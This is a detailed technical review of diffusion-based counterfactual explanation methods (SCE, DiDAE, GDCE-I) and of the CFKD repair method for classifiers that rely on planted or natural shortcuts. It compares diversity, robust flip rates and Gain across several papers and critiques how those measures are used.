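The new coefficient c′ₖ is the highest or lowest value that occurs in a validation set, so the change is large but stays within the range of real images. DiDAE fits a linear approximation of the classifier to choose whichever of the two values leads towards the other decision. A diffusion model then generates the image for z′. It reuses the noise from which it would have reproduced the original image, which mostly preserves pose, layout and texture.

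A small example shows why this can separate overlapping factors. Suppose one direction runs from dark hair (−1) to blond hair (1) and another from male (−1) to female (1). The classifier adds the two coefficients and predicts "blond" if the sum is positive. A blond woman is at (1,1). A method that follows the classifier's gradient moves diagonally towards (0,0) and changes hair and sex together. DiDAE moves either to (−1,1), a woman with dark hair, or to (1,−1), a blond man. The two edits affect many of the same pixels, but each changes only one factor.

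In this example, both edits end with a sum of zero, on the decision boundary. Bender and colleagues observed something similar in their 2026 tests. If a classifier relies on two factors about equally, changing one leaves the other still favouring the original decision, which then has a roughly even chance of flipping. A photograph of a dark-haired woman that the classifier still labels blond is not a counterfactual, but it proves to a developer that something other than hair colour matters. DiDAE can also change two directions together, which the researchers do with larger dictionaries.

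The directions can come from human labels, from the main ways the vectors vary, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions and uses only a few for each image. For the face benchmark, the dictionary had two labelled directions, blond hair and male. DiDAE was therefore given the shortcut by name, whereas SCE had to find it. DiDAE can also rank the directions of a dictionary that was not fitted to the classifier, which is a harder test of whether it finds flaws.

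The method is much faster because it needs no search. On one graphics processor, it produced about 14 face counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

### Three tasks with known shortcuts

The benchmarks use tasks for which the researchers know the shortcut:

- **Square**: Each image contains a small square on a plain background, and the classifier decides whether the square is bright. In the training data, the brightness of the background almost always predicts the answer. Because the background covers far more pixels, the classifier learns to rely on it.
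- **CelebA**: This dataset has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. One classifier detects smiles and another detects blond hair. In one version, the researchers add a copyright tag to a corner of the photographs so that the tag correlates with smiling.
- **Camelyon17**: The classifier decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. In training, all the tumour patches come from one hospital and all the benign patches from another, so the classifier can rely on how each hospital stains its samples.

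### Measuring diversity and robust flips

To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues generate two counterfactuals for an image. An encoder converts the images into meaningful numbers, for example one score for each CelebA attribute. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the original image and the two counterfactuals in these numbers, then

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

On Square, we can describe a change by what it does to the brightness of the square and of the background:

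| Change in one counterfactual | Change in the other | Cosine | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square +0.6 | Square +0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Square +0.6 | Background +0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Square +0.6 | Square +0.6, background +0.6 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Square +0.6 | Square −0.6 | −1 | 2 |

The papers multiply the score by 100. Identical changes score 0, changes to unrelated factors score 100, and opposite changes to the same factor score 200, the maximum. A pair could score 200 if a classifier stopped detecting blond hair both when the hair turned brown and when it turned white. DiVE's penalty avoids this oddity by squaring the cosine. The third row is a bigger concern. A developer would learn that two factors are interdependent by comparing a change in one with a change in both, yet such a pair scores only 29.

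A separate measure tests whether a change exploits a quirk of the weights. The researchers train another copy of the classifier from different starting weights and check whether the counterfactual changes the copy's decision too. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that carry over to the copy. The non-adversarial flip rate also counts the failures:

non-adversarial flip rate = inputs with a flip that carries over ÷ all inputs

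The non-adversarial flip rate, or robust flip rate for short, equals the plain flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate. If a method flips 80 of 100 images and 60 of those flips carry over, its non-adversarial rate is 75% and its robust flip rate is 60%.

### SCE against three other methods

The 2025 comparison included ACE, DiME and FastDiME, which also use a classifier's gradient together with a diffusion model but have no lock. The diversity scores were:

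| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 19.2 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 72.9 |
| CelebA, blond | 46.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 | 75.5 |
| CelebA, smiling with copyright tag | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 30.9 |
| Square | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 95.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 18.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 33.6 |

SCE had the highest score on every task. It scored close to 100 on Square, where the two factors occupy different regions, but the score fell to 7.4 when Bender and colleagues replaced the lock with random restarts. The lower score with the copyright tag is not necessarily a failure, because there is no second factor to report if a classifier relies almost entirely on the tag.

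SCE was less reliable than ACE on the smiling task. It changed the classifier's decision for 81% of images, and 92.6% of those flips carried over, giving a robust flip rate of 75%, compared with 97% for ACE. On Square, however, SCE flipped all the images, while ACE flipped only 3.4%. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to the search getting stuck where the classifier's output hardly changes, a problem that the smoothed copy reduces.

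The images for "blond" show what a second counterfactual can add. SCE could change the decision by changing the hair colour, as it should, but it could also do so by altering features that make a face look male or female, which exposes a shortcut in the classifier.

The images for "smiling" are harder to interpret. One counterfactual hid the smile under heavy makeup, while the other outlined the face in black and left the smile unchanged. The outline might reflect something the classifier learned about faces, or it might be a pattern that happens to affect its output. The paper shows two selected photographs per task, so we can't tell from them how often a second counterfactual reveals a flaw.

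### Why the 2026 scores differ

In March 2026, Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, presented a version of SCE that uses a ready-made image generator instead of training one for each dataset. They also reran the other methods. SCE's diversity hardly changed from 2025, at 74.2 for smiling, 74.6 for blond and 32.2 for Camelyon17. Seven months later, Bender and colleagues reported 22.8 for blond and 0.0 for Camelyon17. The scores for Camelyon17 developed as follows:

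| Method | 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 18.6 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| DiME | 8.3 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| FastDiME | 8.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| SCE | 33.6 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | – | 38.9 | – |
| DiDAE | – | – | 7.9 |

In October, the diversity formula stayed the same but the encoder changed. For Camelyon17, the 2025 encoder was a network that predicted tissue type and hospital, while the October encoder was a different network that measured tumour probability and stain intensity. For CelebA, the number of attributes fell from 40 to two, blondness and maleness. If two counterfactuals both darkened the hair but differed in makeup or glasses, that difference would have raised the diversity score in 2025 but not in October.

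For CelebA, the task changed too. The October classifier learned from data in which a person's sex predicted hair colour in 98% of examples. When Zeid and Bender tested a blond classifier with a similar planted link between hair colour and sex, SCE's diversity was 45.6, compared with 74.6 on the unaltered data. The change of task probably accounts for part of the fall on CelebA, but it can't explain the fall on Camelyon17, where tumours and hospitals matched perfectly in 2025 as well.

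The scores also depend on the averaging, which in October covered only images for which both attempts changed the decision. A method that never changes the decision gets a zero by convention, as one method did on Square. SCE's 0.0 on Camelyon17 could therefore mean that both counterfactuals always made the same change, or that no image had two successful attempts.

The 0.0 also comes from a single run, because each run of SCE on this dataset takes days. Four runs of SCE on Square gave an average diversity of 73.3 with a standard deviation of 42.4. Three runs at about 98 and one at 0 would produce these figures. DiDAE's result on Square, 66.1 with a standard deviation of 38.3, would fit three runs near 88 and one at 0. If a run can score zero even on Square, the easiest task, one zero on Camelyon17 is weak evidence about SCE.

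SCE's lower score may still reflect a real weakness. Bender and colleagues (2026) point out that SCE was built for factors in separate regions, whereas staining affects the whole patch. If the lock blocks one region, SCE can make the same change to the stain elsewhere. But DiDAE, which does not have this restriction, scored only 7.9, and the scores of ACE and DiME also fell well below their 2025 levels, so the change of encoder probably played a large part. Scoring the same counterfactuals with both encoders would show how much the encoder matters.

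Robust flip rates have moved just as much between papers. For SCE on Square, Bender and Morik reported 36.0% in January 2026, compared with 92.1% in October. DiDAE's rate rose from 17.5% to 81.9%. It is safer to compare methods within one benchmark. These are the October results:

| Task | Measure | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE | DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Robust flip rate | 1.2 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 92.1 | 81.9 |
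| Square | Diversity | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| CelebA, blond | Robust flip rate | 25.0 | 19.5 | 8.4 | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| CelebA, blond | Diversity | 20.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 | 22.8 | 71.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Robust flip rate | 19.0 | 49.5 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 58.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 7.9 |

SCE and DiDAE perform similarly on Square, where SCE's lock suits the dataset's factors. On CelebA, SCE flips far more images, while DiDAE's pairs of counterfactuals are far more diverse. However, the encoder used to measure diversity on CelebA was trained on the same labels that define DiDAE's two directions. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that this favours DiDAE but say they found no independent encoder reliable enough to replace it.

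### What a high diversity score can hide

The score compares only two counterfactuals and measures how different their changes are, not how many factors the set covers. For the classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, a pair that removes the hat and the bow tie scores 100 even though neither counterfactual changes the background. Averaging over more pairs would not solve this, because three unrelated changes have the same average score as two.

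SCE usually finds only one or two counterfactuals. In 2025, Bender and colleagues attributed this to how few distinct counterfactuals exist for an image. The lock may also rule out some of those that do exist, as Bender and Morik's remark about masking suggests. A developer who gets two counterfactuals from SCE can't conclude that the classifier relies on two factors.

A method can also score well with changes that mean nothing. Zeid and Bender guided their search on the blond task with gradients from different sources:

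| Source of the gradient | Diversity | Flips that carry over | Robust flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 75.5 | 44.4 | 28.0 |
| SmoothDiff | 75.0 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 74.6 | 55.4 | 36.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 61.3 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| Smoothed copy | 62.4 | 86.7 | 72.0 |

The three middle rows use established techniques for cleaning up or replacing a noisy gradient. The original classifier's gradient scored highest for diversity, although fewer than half of its flips carried over to another copy of the classifier. Its score is probably high because the formula uses a cosine, which depends only on direction, so a faint change counts as much as a strong one. If two faint changes consist mostly of noise, their directions are unrelated and the score is close to 100.

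Counting only flips that carry over removes many such cases but not all, because some patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. In October, Bender and colleagues showed 16 randomly chosen photographs with every attempt by every method. Although SCE had a robust flip rate of 96.5%, its counterfactuals often contained masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. The test may also favour methods like SCE, since Zeid and Bender train the copy that checks the flips in much the same way as the smoothed copy that guides the search.

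For these reasons, the October paper gives the most weight to Gain, the share of a model's errors that a repair removes, then to the random photographs, and the least to the scores. Several of the researchers who now doubt the scores also introduced them, and DiDAE looks better under this order than under the old one. But the objections hold whichever method they favour, and anyone can check the random photographs by eye.

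### Robust flips as sufficiency on graphs

Graph classifiers make the search harder in another way. A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A bond can't be partly added, and adding a whole one can make the molecule chemically invalid. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) presents GDCE-I, a method that can add or remove edges and change the types of atoms and bonds. It records the random choices with which a diffusion model would reproduce the original graph, then generates a graph again with the same choices but a different target class. Most of the graph stays the same, because a node or edge changes only if the new class makes another value much more likely.

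Bechtoldt and Bender take their criteria, including sufficiency, from the 2025 work on SCE, but measure sufficiency by the robust flip rate. They argue that a sufficient explanation has to map the decision boundary across many inputs instead of succeeding on a few. Their method returns one counterfactual per graph, and the score does not include diversity.

Diversity and the robust flip rate measure sufficiency in different senses. Diversity measures how much the counterfactuals for one input differ, which matters to an applicant who can't follow the first suggestion. The robust flip rate is the share of inputs for which a developer gets at least one reliable counterfactual. A method could reach a robust flip rate of 100% by changing hair colour in every photograph, without revealing that sex also matters. A method that flips only one photograph in a hundred can still have a diversity of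 100 if the two counterfactuals for that photograph differ.

The choice of measure affects which method wins. On the October paper's blond task, SCE leads on robust flip rate (96.5 to 58.9), while DiDAE leads on diversity (71.8 to 22.8). The paper lists both measures under sufficiency, so readers can at least see the conflict.

One counterfactual per input can still reveal several factors if different inputs lead to different changes, as they did for Russell's law students. But a search for the smallest change will keep missing a factor that always needs a larger change than another. The Benzene dataset shows the limits of flip rates. The classifier has to detect a benzene ring, which is made of six carbon atoms, and GDCE-I often destroys the ring by replacing one of them. Repeating this across hundreds of molecules confirms that the classifier responds to the ring, but gives little information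 about anything else it might use.

GDCE-I had the highest robust flip rate on all four datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | GDCE-I | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | Whether a molecule causes mutations | 88.6% | 58.6% |
| Benzene | Whether it contains a benzene ring | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| PROTEINS | Whether a protein is an enzyme | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| TWITTER | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | 95.4% | 47.4% |

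The second-best method on Mutagenicity flipped the classifier's prediction for 92.2% of the molecules, but more than a third of those flips did not carry over to another copy of the classifier. On Benzene, a method called D4Explainer flipped the prediction for only 29% of the molecules, but all of those flips carried over.

Even when a flip carries over, the counterfactual may not be a possible molecule. A standard chemistry program accepted 74% of GDCE-I's counterfactuals as valid on Mutagenicity but only 36% on Benzene, though that was still the best result for that dataset. The recorded random choices also contributed less than the design suggests. When Bechtoldt and Bender sampled fresh ones on Mutagenicity, the robust flip rate fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%, and the counterfactuals preserved slightly more of the original molecule.

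The scores depend on the classifier as well as the method. When Bechtoldt and Bender replaced the classifiers used in earlier papers with one common classifier, the plain flip rates of two competing methods on Mutagenicity fell, one from 98.4% to 68.8% and the other from 82.0% to 62.2%, while GDCE-I's rose from 90.8% to 97.0%.

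## Repair experiments with planted shortcuts

Flip rates and diversity scores describe counterfactuals but don't measure whether those counterfactuals help a developer repair a model. To test this, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, train a classifier that relies on it, and correct the classifier using its own counterfactuals. Because they know what the shortcut is, they can measure how much of the damage the correction undoes.

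The main method is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) combined it with SCE in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate a teacher. In CFKD, a person or a program teaches the student by judging its counterfactuals.

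### One round of CFKD

Each round has four steps:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Show the teacher the image and its counterfactual side by side. The teacher decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it has, the counterfactual is "true". If only something irrelevant has changed, it is "false", even though the classifier's decision flipped.
3. Add each false counterfactual to the training data with the label of the original image.
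4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.

The 2025 paper illustrates this with the classifier for blond hair. Suppose its training data contain 392 blond women and only 8 blond men. The classifier correctly labels a photograph of one of these women as blond. SCE looks for a similar image that the classifier labels "not blond" and returns an image of a blond man. Since the face has changed but the hair is still blond, the teacher judges the counterfactual false, and the image is added to the training data with the label "blond".

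A small model shows why this picture helps. Let the classifier's score be

a·h + b·s

where h is 1 for blond hair and −1 for dark hair, and s is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The classifier predicts "blond" if the score is positive. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the blond woman scores 1.5 and the blond man −0.5, so changing the sex flips the decision. To classify both correctly, the classifier needs a to be greater than b.

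Training pushes b down further. It minimises a loss ℓ, which falls as the score for the correct label rises. The usual loss function is convex (its graph curves upwards), so for one blond woman and one blond man

ℓ(a + b) + ℓ(a − b) ≥ 2ℓ(a)

With equal numbers of blond women and blond men, the total loss for any given a is lowest at b = 0, so the classifier does best by ignoring sex, which is the invariance the developer wants. With 392 women and 8 men, the women dominate the total loss, and a positive b lowers it. If half of the women's counterfactuals change only their sex, the number of blond men rises from 8 to 204.

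A developer could also balance the data by counting each of the 8 photographs 49 times, but the classifier might memorise those eight faces. Each of the 196 new pictures comes from a different woman's photograph, so they vary much more.

In the 2023 version, the search continued past the decision boundary until the classifier was 80% confident in the other class. Training on images that lie right on the boundary hardly moves it.

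### Whether true counterfactuals join the training data

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about which counterfactuals are added to the training data. Its text adds both true and false ones, with the true ones labelled as the new class, but its algorithm listing adds only the false ones. The 2023 algorithm added both, and the 2025 text describes the step in nearly the same words, so that description is probably left over from the earlier version.

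Later papers discard true counterfactuals. These typically belong to groups that are already large, so adding them would increase the imbalance, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

That is correct if the counterfactual changes both features and turns the blond woman into a dark-haired man. But if it changes only her hair, the result is a dark-haired woman, who is as rare as a blond man in data where nearly all the dark-haired people are men. Adding her image with the label "not blond" would weaken the shortcut too, so CFKD may be discarding useful images. None of these papers compares the two rules.

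### How to measure a repair

Ordinary accuracy hides a shortcut if the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. The researchers therefore divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, and average the accuracy over the groups. On Square, a classifier that uses only the background gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so its average group accuracy is 50%. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected classifier came close to this, with an average group accuracy of 51.1% on the test images, although it was right on 97.5% of the validation images, which contained the shortcut.

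Gain is the share of errors that the repair removes:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the error rate falls from 40% to 10%, and Gain is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. A rise from 96% to 99% gives the same Gain. The papers usually express Gain as a percentage, and it is negative if the repair lowers accuracy.

Developers can't calculate either measure without test data that is free of the shortcut. For developers who lack such data, Bender and colleagues in 2023 proposed feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for validation images that the teacher judges to be true. In a test with a planted shift in brightness, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on data without the shortcut, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

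Feedback accuracy can miss a shortcut when the search returns only one counterfactual per image. If every counterfactual darkens the hair, the teacher accepts them all and feedback accuracy reaches 100%, even if the classifier also relies on sex. Asking for a second, different counterfactual for each image could expose the remaining shortcut.

### Results with 1,000 images per task

For the main comparison in 2025, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images per task and set the correlation between label and shortcut to 0.96. In a balanced dataset, this means that the shortcut matches the label in 98% of images. They compared CFKD with five other methods:

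- **DiffAug** adds variations of the training images made by a diffusion model, without considering what the classifier gets wrong.
- **GroupDRO** gives more weight during training to the groups on which the classifier does worst.
- **DFR** retrains only the classifier's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction that represents the shortcut inside the network and removes it.
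- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

The last four methods need to know which images contain the shortcut, and the researchers gave them perfect labels. The average group accuracies were:

| Method | Square | Smiling with copyright tag | Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| DiffAug | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 |
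| GroupDRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| DFR | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 |

CFKD had the highest accuracy on three of the four tasks. Measured by Gain, it removed 89% of the errors on Square, 58% on the smiling task and 52% on Camelyon17, but only 23% on the blond task. RR-ClArC did better on Camelyon17, especially on the worst of the four groups, where Delzer and Bender report an accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 45.9% for CFKD.

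CFKD also worked on Square and the smiling task when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. GroupDRO and DFR can't be used in that case because two of the groups are empty. CFKD fills these groups with generated images.

Repair improved accuracy less when the classifier used features from UNI, a foundation model for tissue images. With UNI's weights frozen, CFKD raised average group accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR raised it to 73.6%.

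Bender and colleagues argue that the comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because its rivals received perfect labels for the shortcut. But CFKD also had help in these tests from an "oracle" teacher, a classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. The 2023 paper acknowledges that anyone who had such data should train the final classifier on them. The oracle stands in for a human expert, who would have to judge hundreds or thousands of images.

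CFKD improved classifiers even when the researchers had planted no correlation. They infer that it removed other, unknown shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the oracle had learned more about the task in general than the classifiers and passed this on through its judgements.

### Changing the teacher or the explainer

To test whether the teacher's judgements matter, Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on Square, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The oracle gave the best result. A person also improved the classifier, as did a program that checked whether the changed pixels lay in the relevant part of the image. A teacher that accepted and rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the classifier's performance to chance. The improvement therefore depended on the teacher's knowledge, not only on the additional images.

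They also replaced SCE with other methods for generating counterfactuals. The average group accuracies after repair were:

| Explainer | Square | Smiling with copyright tag | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| FastDiME | 88.1 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| DiME | 51.1 | 62.1 | 48.4 |
| ACE | 51.1 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| No repair | 51.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 |

Only SCE worked on all three tasks. Bender and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures partly to lack of diversity, and also to searches that get stuck and a bias towards small features. The smiling task counts against the role of diversity, because ACE did as well there as SCE even though its counterfactuals for this task were far less diverse in the separate SCE benchmark. On Square, ACE had a more basic problem, since it flipped hardly any images in that benchmark.

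### The reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with GroupDRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on nine datasets. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six and came second on two. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, so this is not independent confirmation. CFKD's scores on the five datasets that appear in both papers are identical to the decimal, so they almost certainly come from the same runs.

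The new evidence comes from four asymmetric datasets. In these, the shortcut appears in half the images of one class but only 2% of the other, so there is one very small group instead of two:

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling with copyright tag | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
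| Blond | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD brought large improvements on the first three datasets, but on Camelyon17 worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The method therefore can't be relied on to help with every shortcut, even when the teacher is an oracle.

The conditions were hard for the rival methods. Outside the follicle dataset, DFR had only eight images per group for retraining, and in most cases the classifier already got all of them right, which left almost nothing to correct. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images unseen by the classifier, but Delzer and Bender did not set any aside because every method had to work with the same data. They also chose the rivals' settings using a validation set with just two images in each small group, so a poor setting could be selected for getting both right.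 They decided when to stop training CFKD by feedback accuracy, which draws on the oracle, so part of CFKD's lead may come from a better way of choosing the final model.

However, the rivals would do worse in practice, where nobody supplies perfect labels for the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain labels with SpRAy, a tool that groups images by which pixels influenced the classifier. It produced no usable labels for the blond task. On the smiling task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the small groups belonged there, and RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% with these labels. A CFKD teacher only has to recognise a smile or blond hair and doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance.

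### Repairs with DiDAE

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues used CFKD to compare DiDAE with earlier explainers. Each method supplied 800 training counterfactuals for a single round, with an oracle as teacher. The Gains, in percent, were:

| Explainer | Square | Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 38.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
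| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

DiDAE led on the blond task and on Camelyon17, while SCE led on Square. The lead on Camelyon17 is uncertain, since DiDAE's four runs had a standard deviation of 10 points and SCE had only one run. On the blond task, DiDAE had the advantage of a labelled direction for the shortcut.

Gain also varies widely between runs and between papers. ACE's result on Square has a standard deviation as large as its mean, which would be consistent with two runs with a Gain of about 78 and two with none. For FastDiME on Square, the Gain was −3.3 in the 2025 paper on SCE, about 76 when calculated from the accuracies in the CFKD paper, and 66.3 in October 2026. As with diversity scores, it is safer to compare methods within one paper.

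DiDAE can reduce the teacher's work because every counterfactual comes from a known direction, so the teacher can judge a whole direction at once from a collage of examples. With two directions, 400 counterfactuals for each and five classifiers to repair, this takes 2 judgements instead of 4,000. In a single run on Square, judging whole directions gave a Gain of 80.1, compared with 79.2 when the oracle judged individual images. On the blond task, Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9 because the directions were less cleanly separated, so one label for a whole direction wrongly accepted or rejected some images.

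If the shortcut's direction is known, a developer might prefer to remove it from the foundation model's representation and retrain the classifier. Bender and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that takes the representation as input. Removing the direction gave a Gain of 53.4 on Square and 22.6 on the blond task, whereas CFKD gave 84.7 and 70.6. They explain that a foundation model stores a concept in several redundant directions, so removing one leaves information about a person's sex in the others. Generating a picture of a blond man changes every sign of sex that the generator can render, and the classifier learns to ignore those signs wherever they are stored. The same redundancy undermines experiments that remove one component of a network at a time.

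### How much diversity adds

The most direct evidence about diversity comes from the 2025 paper on SCE. Bender and colleagues switched off one part of the method at a time and repaired a classifier on Square with the resulting counterfactuals:

| Version of SCE | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Random restarts instead of the lock | 7.4 | 89.9 |
| No sparsifier | 6.5 | 68.7 |
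| No restriction to the data manifold | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| No smoothed copy of the classifier | 37.0 | 0.0 |

Gain did not follow diversity when parts of the method were removed. Removing the lock almost eliminated diversity but lowered Gain by only 3.5 points, while removing any other part lowered Gain far more. Without the sparsifier, diversity was about as low as without the lock, yet Gain was 21 points lower. Without the restriction to the manifold, diversity stayed fairly high, but Gain collapsed.

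The loss of 3.5 points is not trivial relative to the number of errors that remain. The complete method left 6.6% of the original errors, and the version without the lock left 10.1%, about 50% more. But the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The October results also suggest that diversity matters little on Square. SCE's diversity varied greatly between its four runs, but its Gain had a standard deviation of only 1.0. With four runs, this means that none was more than about two points below the average, so even the least diverse run must have repaired the classifier almost as well as the others. DiME and FastDiME had diversity scores below 1 on Square and still removed about two-thirds of the errors. Bender and colleagues concede in their appendix that a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough for a simple dataset and that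 diversity may not be necessary.

This result is to be expected because Square has one relevant feature and one planted shortcut. If the first counterfactual for an image changes the background, a different one will usually change the square itself, and CFKD discards it as a true counterfactual. The lock raises the diversity score to nearly 100 without adding anything to the training data, so a large benefit was unlikely in this experiment.

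Diversity can help more when the classifier relies on the relevant feature as well as the shortcut. On the blond task, the first counterfactual for a woman may only darken her hair. That is no use to CFKD, but a second counterfactual that has to leave her hair unchanged may turn her into a blond man. DiDAE's results fit this explanation, since its diversity and Gain were both higher than SCE's on this task. But the two methods also differ in other ways. SCE often flipped the decision with masks and strange textures, which teach a classifier little about blond men. On Camelyon17, DiDAE's diversity was only 7.9, yet its Gain was nearly the same as on the blond task.

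The experiment with the lock also doesn't compare one counterfactual per image with several different ones, because random restarts still produce several per image, even if they look alike. None of these papers makes that comparison while keeping the total number of training images the same, though it is the one a developer would most like to see.

### Variety across images

CFKD retrains on counterfactuals from the whole dataset, so they can be varied even if each image contributes only one, as with Russell's law students. The diversity score doesn't measure this variety because it compares counterfactuals for the same image. Suppose a classifier relies on both a person's sex and a copyright tag. The smallest change that flips the decision removes the tag in some photographs and changes the person's sex in others. One counterfactual for each of 800 photographs will then reveal both shortcuts.

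Even a shortcut that rarely provides the smallest change is hard to miss. If it does so for one image in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that none of 800 counterfactuals changes it is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

A developer can expect about eight examples, which may be enough to notice the flaw but too few to repair it. The training data in our example already contained eight blond men, and the classifier still learned the shortcut. If the search has to produce a second, different counterfactual for every image, it could supply hundreds of examples of the rarer change.

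Repeating CFKD can reveal a shortcut that always requires a larger change than another, which variety across images can't do. Once the classifier has unlearned the easier shortcut, the next search has to find another way to change the prediction. In 2023, Bender and colleagues allowed up to five rounds on most datasets and twelve when the shortcut matched the label in every image. The reproducibility study and the October 2026 comparison used only one round, so any such shortcut would have stayed hidden.

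### Two shortcuts in one model

The case for diversity is strongest when a model has several flaws, and the 2025 CFKD paper states that the method scales effectively to several shortcuts. None of the five papers tests this by planting two shortcuts in one model. In 2023, Bender and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut (a copyright tag, a shift in brightness and a shift in colour), but planted each in a separate version of the dataset. Delzer and Bender say that they consider one shortcut at a time and that CFKD "theoretically has no problems" with several.

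The argument that CFKD scales to multiple shortcuts is reasonable. If two shortcuts each match the label in 98% of images, independently of each other, both contradict it in only 0.04%. A training set of 800 images will probably contain no such image, so methods like GroupDRO and DFR have no examples from that group to use. CFKD can generate the missing images, and the teacher's task stays the same because it only involves checking the relevant feature.

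But interdependent shortcuts could still cause trouble. Let us add a copyright tag to the small model of the blond classifier:

0.5·h + s + t

where t is 1 if the tag is present and −1 if it is absent. A blond woman with a tag scores 2.5. Changing only her sex or only the tag lowers the score to 0.5, so the classifier still predicts "blond". The decision is overdetermined, and a search that changes one thing at a time finds no counterfactual at all. Changing both shortcuts gives −1.5 and flips the decision. The teacher would see that the hair is still blond and add the image with its original label, which would teach the classifier to rely less on both.

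To repair this classifier, the search must therefore be able to change two irrelevant features together. SCE's sparsifier and lock both make this harder, and DiDAE changed only one direction at a time in the test on faces.

Some of the classifiers in these experiments may have had a second shortcut by accident. Delzer and Bender noticed that a black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue in one version of Camelyon17, and that SpRAy grouped some of the CelebA photographs by background colour instead of sex. They had no labels for these features, so they could not measure whether CFKD removed the classifiers' reliance on them.

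## Shortcuts found in data where nobody planted them

Nobody planted the black bar in the Camelyon17 images, and developers usually face flaws of this kind. Delzer and Bender describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

Researchers who plant a shortcut know where to look for it. A naturally occurring shortcut tests whether a method can draw attention to a feature nobody suspected. A developer who notices a suspicious change must then show that the classifier relies on the changed feature and that the feature is irrelevant to the task.

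### Follicle size in a toxicity test

CFKD, the repair method that uses a teacher's verdicts on counterfactuals, grew out of such a case. To test whether a chemical harms reproduction, toxicologists examine the ovaries of female rats whose mothers received it. They count the follicles, the structures in which egg cells develop, and compare the counts with those of untreated animals. They have to count early ("primordial") and growing follicles separately. Counting them on microscope images takes highly trained staff a long time, so researchers from the chemical company BASF and from Berlin set out to automate it.

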